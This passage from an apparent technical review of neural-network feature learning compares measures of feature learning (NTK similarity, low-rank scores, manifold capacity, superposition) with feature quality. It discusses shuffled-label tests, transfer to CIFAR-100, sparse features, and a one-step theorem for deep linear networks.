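Researchers need a correct ranking of networks to judge whether a measure ranks them correctly. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* calls the inverse of the output scale a "tunable ground truth" for the degree of feature learning. Chou and colleagues use the same standard when they repeat the experiment, and Nam and colleagues divide the targets, which has much the same effect.

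Testing capacity and the low-rank measure against the output scale isn't strictly circular, because researchers set the scale before training and it appears in neither measure's formula. Either measure could have failed the test. But the reason to trust the output scale is the theorem by Chizat and colleagues that a large scale keeps a network close to its linear approximation. A measure that follows the scale has therefore been tested against only one view of feature learning. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it also captures the structure of the task or the usefulness of the features.

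The argument becomes circular when a measure and the scale disagree. In Nam and colleagues' test with smaller targets, similarity to the initial kernel didn't follow the scale, and they took this as a fault of the similarity score. Someone who defines feature learning by how far the kernel moves could conclude instead that the scale hadn't controlled feature learning in those networks. The results are consistent with both interpretations. Similarly, if researchers choose capacity as a measure because it rises in rich training, they can't then present that rise as a discovery about rich training.

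The output scale is also less dependable than "ground truth" suggests. Its effect depends on the optimizer, as Singh and colleagues found for Adam. Chou and colleagues write of their grokking experiments that larger initial weights in the last layer push a network towards the rich regime. This is the reverse of the usual result and probably a slip, but it shows that the standard is easy to get wrong.

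A better way to check a measure is to test it on cases where all the definitions of feature learning agree. Nam and colleagues' work includes two such cases, a network in which only the last layer trained and one that weight decay shrank to almost nothing. Synthetic tasks with a known hidden direction provide another. But these cases are all extremes, so they can't show whether a ResNet that scores 0.025 has learned more than one that scores 0.053.

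## Whether more feature learning means better features

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the *strength* of feature learning (how much training changes the representation) and the *quality* of the features (how much they help the network predict new examples). They claim that existing definitions of feature learning measure only strength, and that strength doesn't determine quality, so a network whose representation has changed a lot hasn't necessarily improved its features.

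### The feature-learning gap

To put a number on quality, Göring and colleagues compare a network with a kernel method whose features existed before training. They train the network on P examples, fit the same examples with the network's NTK, and define the *feature-learning gap* as

Δ(P) = test error of the NTK predictor − test error of the network.

A positive gap means that the network found something useful that the NTK lacked.

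Their main test case is a *staircase function*. The inputs are 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is

z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇.

One can order these products so that each contains at least one input that the earlier ones don't. This helps a network, because once it has found z₇, it can find z₂z₇ more easily, and so on up the staircase. The order doesn't help the NTK of a very wide fully connected network, because this NTK treats all products of the same number of inputs alike, and there are 2,035,800 different products of seven inputs out of 30.

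With more than about 1,000 examples, the network's test error was orders of magnitude below the NTK's. The same happened for polynomials that depend on 3 directions in a 20-dimensional input. Under µP, the number of examples the network needed to far outperform the NTK didn't depend on its width, provided the network was wide enough.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the NTK of a wide ResNet performed about as well as the network up to about 10,000 training images. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the NTK's leading eigenfunctions, which capture much of the image labels but little of the staircase function. The NTK of a convolutional network favours smooth, local patterns, which suit photographs. A network can therefore predict well with features that barely change, if the initial ones already fit the task.

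### Training on shuffled labels

A large network can memorize randomly shuffled training labels, but it learns nothing that holds for new examples. Göring and colleagues therefore test measures of feature learning by comparing their values for networks trained on true and shuffled labels. If the values are similar, the measure can't be tracking feature quality. They applied this test to measures based on the NTK, the feature kernel and superposition.

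The NTK measure is 1 minus the CKA between the initial and final NTK. On CIFAR-10 it didn't distinguish true from shuffled labels. It seemed to work on the staircase function, where it rose at around 3,000 examples for true labels but not for shuffled ones. Göring and colleagues then multiplied the network's output by 100, which should push training towards the lazy regime. The difference between true and shuffled labels disappeared, while the test error hardly moved. (They also describe the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable at this scale, which is hard to reconcile with an almost unchanged test error.)

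This shows that the NTK measure is an unreliable guide to test error. A network that stayed close to its linearization would have roughly the NTK's much higher error, so the result doesn't show that a lazy network can learn a staircase function. These networks were trained with AdamW, and with that optimizer a larger output doesn't necessarily keep the parameters near their starting point. Perhaps the NTK changed by similar amounts for both sets of labels, or by too little for CKA to detect.

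The feature-kernel measure is the number of the last layer's leading eigenfunctions needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. A small count means strong feature learning. For example, if the first four eigenfunctions account for 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of the output, the running total passes 95% at the third, so the count is 3. On both CIFAR-10 and the staircase function, the running totals looked much the same for true and shuffled labels.

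Nam and colleagues found the same with their low-rank measure, which compares the last layer's features with the outputs and is 0 for the richest networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, shuffling a different share of the labels each time, and it always fitted all its training labels.

| Share of labels shuffled | Test accuracy | Low-rank measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| 10% | 66.1% | 0.042 |
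| All | 9.5% | 0.034 |

Accuracy fell from 95% to chance, but the first and last scores differ by less than the variation between runs. A network needs about ten features to output ten classes, whether or not the classes are meaningful.

The superposition measure is *feature dimensionality*, the share of a dimension that a layer gives to one feature. Göring and colleagues calculated it for networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, trained on the staircase function, and the results varied by layer. In the first layer, with 20,000 examples and true labels, most values were near zero and a few were larger. This pattern is consistent with the target, which depends on only 8 of its 30 inputs. The pattern didn't appear with 100 examples or with shuffled labels.

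In the last layer, the patterns were reversed. The network with shuffled labels had mostly zeros and a few larger values, while the one with true labels had a diffuse spread. The test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with true labels, so someone who examined only the last layer would have picked the wrong network as the one with good features.

The first layer does seem to indicate feature quality. The share of zeros among its values rose at about the number of examples where the network began to beat the NTK. But as Göring and colleagues point out, researchers usually don't know which inputs matter, so they can't check whether the few larger values belong to the right features. The values also depend on the output scale, and multiplying the output by 10,000 moved them towards zero.

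### When richer training does worse

Shuffled labels leave a network no useful features to find. Richer training can also do worse when useful features exist.

One example is the set of digit images described earlier, whose ten label pixels are correct only in training. Nam and colleagues' fully trained network got 10.0% of the test images right, no better than guessing, while the network with only its last layer trained got 74.4%. The fully trained network was the richer one, with a low-rank score of 0.0087 compared with 0.63. Its output used only its ten leading features, which were irrelevant to the digits in the test images. The same features would have been perfect on images like those in training, so their quality depended on which images the network had to classify.

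Stronger feature learning can also produce features that transfer worse to new classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of output scales, then trained a new linear layer on their last hidden activations to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As the output scale fell and training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 first rose, then dropped sharply when the scale was reduced about tenfold further. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a corrupted version of its images kept improving.

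Neural collapse suggests one reason. If every image landed on one of ten points in activation space, a new last layer could recognize at most ten of the 100 classes, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 10%. Networks don't collapse this completely on new images, but very rich training may remove differences within the original classes that are needed to tell the new classes apart. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the new classes' activations changed differently in the two architectures. In VGG-11, each class's cloud of activations grew wider relative to its distance from the origin, while in ResNet-18 it spread over more dimensions.

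Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, study why feature learning helps modern architectures classify images but makes fully connected networks worse on the same images. They attribute the harm to sparsity. Feature learning can produce a sparse representation, one with few active units. Such a representation is essential when the target varies much more in some directions than in others, but it isn't smooth enough when the target is constant or smooth along certain directions.

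A sparse network can have trouble fitting even a constant function on a circle. Suppose its ReLU units point in equally spaced directions around the circle, and each outputs the cosine of the angle between its direction and a given point, or zero if the cosine is negative. To fit the constant, the sum of the outputs should be the same at every point. With four units, the largest sum is 41% above the smallest. With eight units the difference is 8%, and with 16 it is 2%. A sparse network has too few units to average out this variation, as a lazy network with thousands of random units can.

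Petrini and colleagues calculated how test error falls as the number of training examples grows, and found that methods without feature learning generalize better on such targets, even with high-dimensional inputs. They also found that feature learning made the predictors for images sparser and less smooth. The problem here is that the form of the learned features doesn't suit the target, not that the data contain a misleading pattern like the label pixels.

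### One gradient step in a deep linear network

In one simple case, theory gives conditions that guarantee a benefit from feature learning, and others that rule it out. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study a single gradient step in an infinitely wide linear network with mean-field scaling. Before the step, every layer has the same feature kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′/d, where d is the number of inputs. After a step with learning rate η on P examples with labels y, the kernel of layer ℓ is

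K_ℓ = K + (η²c_ℓ/P²) K y yᵀ K, with c_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The new term has rank one. Each entry of the vector Ky is the sum of all training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to one input. Two inputs that both resemble positively labeled examples therefore become more similar.

The factor c_ℓ is 1, 5 and 14 in the first three layers and 385 in the tenth. It grows because shifts accumulate from layer to layer. If the activation vector in layer one shifts by a length of 1, then in layer two that shift and the layer's own update each contribute 1 in the same direction, making 2. The random weights also turn part of the shift from layer one into an unrelated direction, where it has length 1. The squared lengths add up to 4 + 1 = 5, and the same reasoning gives 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 in layer three.

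To test whether the new kernel is better, Bhandarkar and Hanin use it in ridge regression. They find that it multiplies all of the old kernel's predictions by the same number, which is at least 1. Suppose the old kernel K is the identity on the training examples and the ridge is 1, so each training prediction is half its label. If the step raises the kernel's eigenvalue along the labels from 1 to 4, each training prediction becomes 4/5 of its label, and every prediction is 1.6 times the old one. Without a ridge, the two kernels give identical predictions.

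Multiplying the predictions has a different effect from changing the ridge. Suppose the initial kernel has eigenvalue 10 in a strong direction and 1 in a weak one. The table shows the share of the labels that the regression reproduces in each direction.

| Method | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge of 1 | 91% | 50% |
| Ridge of 5 | 67% | 17% |
| Ridge of 5, predictions multiplied by 1.5 | 100% | 25% |

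A very large step produces a multiplier of about 1.5 if the labels lie almost entirely along the strong direction. No ridge alone can produce the last row. That row is the best of the three if the strong direction contains the signal and the weak direction contains mostly noise. If the signal is spread over both, the extra shrinking of the weak direction can do more harm than good.

Bhandarkar and Hanin make this precise for inputs that have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. The target is linear and varies along a direction whose cosine with the high-variance direction is ρ. The labels contain noise of variance σ², and there are fewer examples than inputs, with ψ = P/d. They prove that some combination of step and ridge beats the best ridge alone if

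(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

The table gives these limits when there are five times as many inputs as examples.

| Extra variance γ | Lower limit on ρ²/σ² | Upper limit on ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.79 |

With noise of variance 1, the ratio ρ²/σ² can't exceed 1, so no alignment satisfies the condition for γ = 1. For γ = 10, a cosine between 0.36 and 0.69 satisfies it, and for γ = 100, any cosine above 0.26 does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its upper limit only ensures that some ridge regularization is useful, so the advantage may continue above that limit.

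If the inputs have no high-variance direction, or if that direction is perpendicular to the target, the step can't help. The best method is then ridge regression on the initial kernel with a ridge of σ², and when the labels are noisy, every combination that includes a learned kernel does worse.

The strength of the step, however, is η²c_ℓ/d, which doesn't depend on γ, ρ or σ. The step has little effect when this number is close to zero. With 10,000 inputs and a learning rate of 100, it is 1, 5 and 14 in the first three layers. With a learning rate of 1, it reaches 1 only at about layer 31. An engineer can therefore make the step as strong as they like, but whether it helps depends only on the data. This is the clearest support for Göring and colleagues' claim, because it comes from a proof and doesn't rely on shuffled labels or a misleading pattern.

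It is also a narrow case. Bhandarkar and Hanin point out that Ba and colleagues found one step can improve predictions in two-layer nonlinear networks even when the inputs have the same variance in every direction, so a high-variance direction is not always needed. The analysis also stops after one step, and it evaluates ridge regression on a hidden layer's kernel instead of the network's own output.

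### Objections to the separation

A defender of the existing measures can reply that a network trained on shuffled labels does learn features for those labels, and that it fails on new images because the labels follow no rule. If so, the measures correctly indicate strong feature learning, and the tests show only that strong feature learning isn't sufficient for good predictions. The tests don't settle whether stronger feature learning goes with better features among networks trained on the same true labels.

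Some of Nam and colleagues' results suggest that more feature learning often means better features. They varied the learning rate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the weight decay for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Setting varied | Value | Test accuracy | Low-rank measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 66.3% | 0.053 |
| | 0.05 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
| | 0.2 | 74.5% | 0.039 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 93.5% | 0.05 |
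| | 0.0001 | 94.1% | 0.015 |
| | 0.001 | 94.8% | 0.003 |

In both experiments the richest network was also the most accurate. In a third, Nam and colleagues increased the number of training images, and the test error and the low-rank measure both began to fall faster at roughly the same point, about 1,000 images for the test error. But the gain in accuracy varied greatly, from 12 points in the first experiment, where the score was half as high, to only 1.3 points in the second, where it was 17 times lower. The objection also doesn't apply to the results on label pixels or the transfer to CIFAR-100, because those networks trained on correct labels and richer training still did worse.

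Another objection is that some measures do follow quality, including one that Göring and colleagues themselves report. They changed the eigenfunction count to measure how well the leading eigenfunctions reproduce the target instead of the network's own output, and the new measure closely followed the test error on the staircase function. The eigenfunctions therefore contain information about quality, but extracting it requires the target.

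Manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates the classes in activation space, also uses the correct labels. In the one-step theorem described earlier, accuracy rises with capacity. In the transfer experiment, capacity calculated for the CIFAR-100 classes correlated strongly with accuracy on them. Göring and colleagues didn't test capacity, so their results aren't evidence against it. But capacity describes only the classes used to calculate it, so someone who calculated it only for CIFAR-10 could easily miss the drop on CIFAR-100.

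The feature-learning gap has weaknesses too. It measures improvement over a baseline, so it is zero whether both the network and the NTK have 1% error or both have 50%. It also depends on which kernel is the baseline. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, the ordinary VGG-11 beat its lazy version by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but beat a random-features method by only 5.5. Part of the 28-point gap comes from the lazy network's poor fit to its training data rather than from the quality of the ordinary network's features.

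A more direct test of feature quality would fit the same kind of linear layer to the hidden activations before and after training and compare the errors on new examples. The choice of baseline matters less for staircase functions, because earlier results collected by Göring and colleagues show that any fixed kernel needs far more examples than a network. No such result is available for photographs, so a better kernel could shrink the gap without any change in the network.
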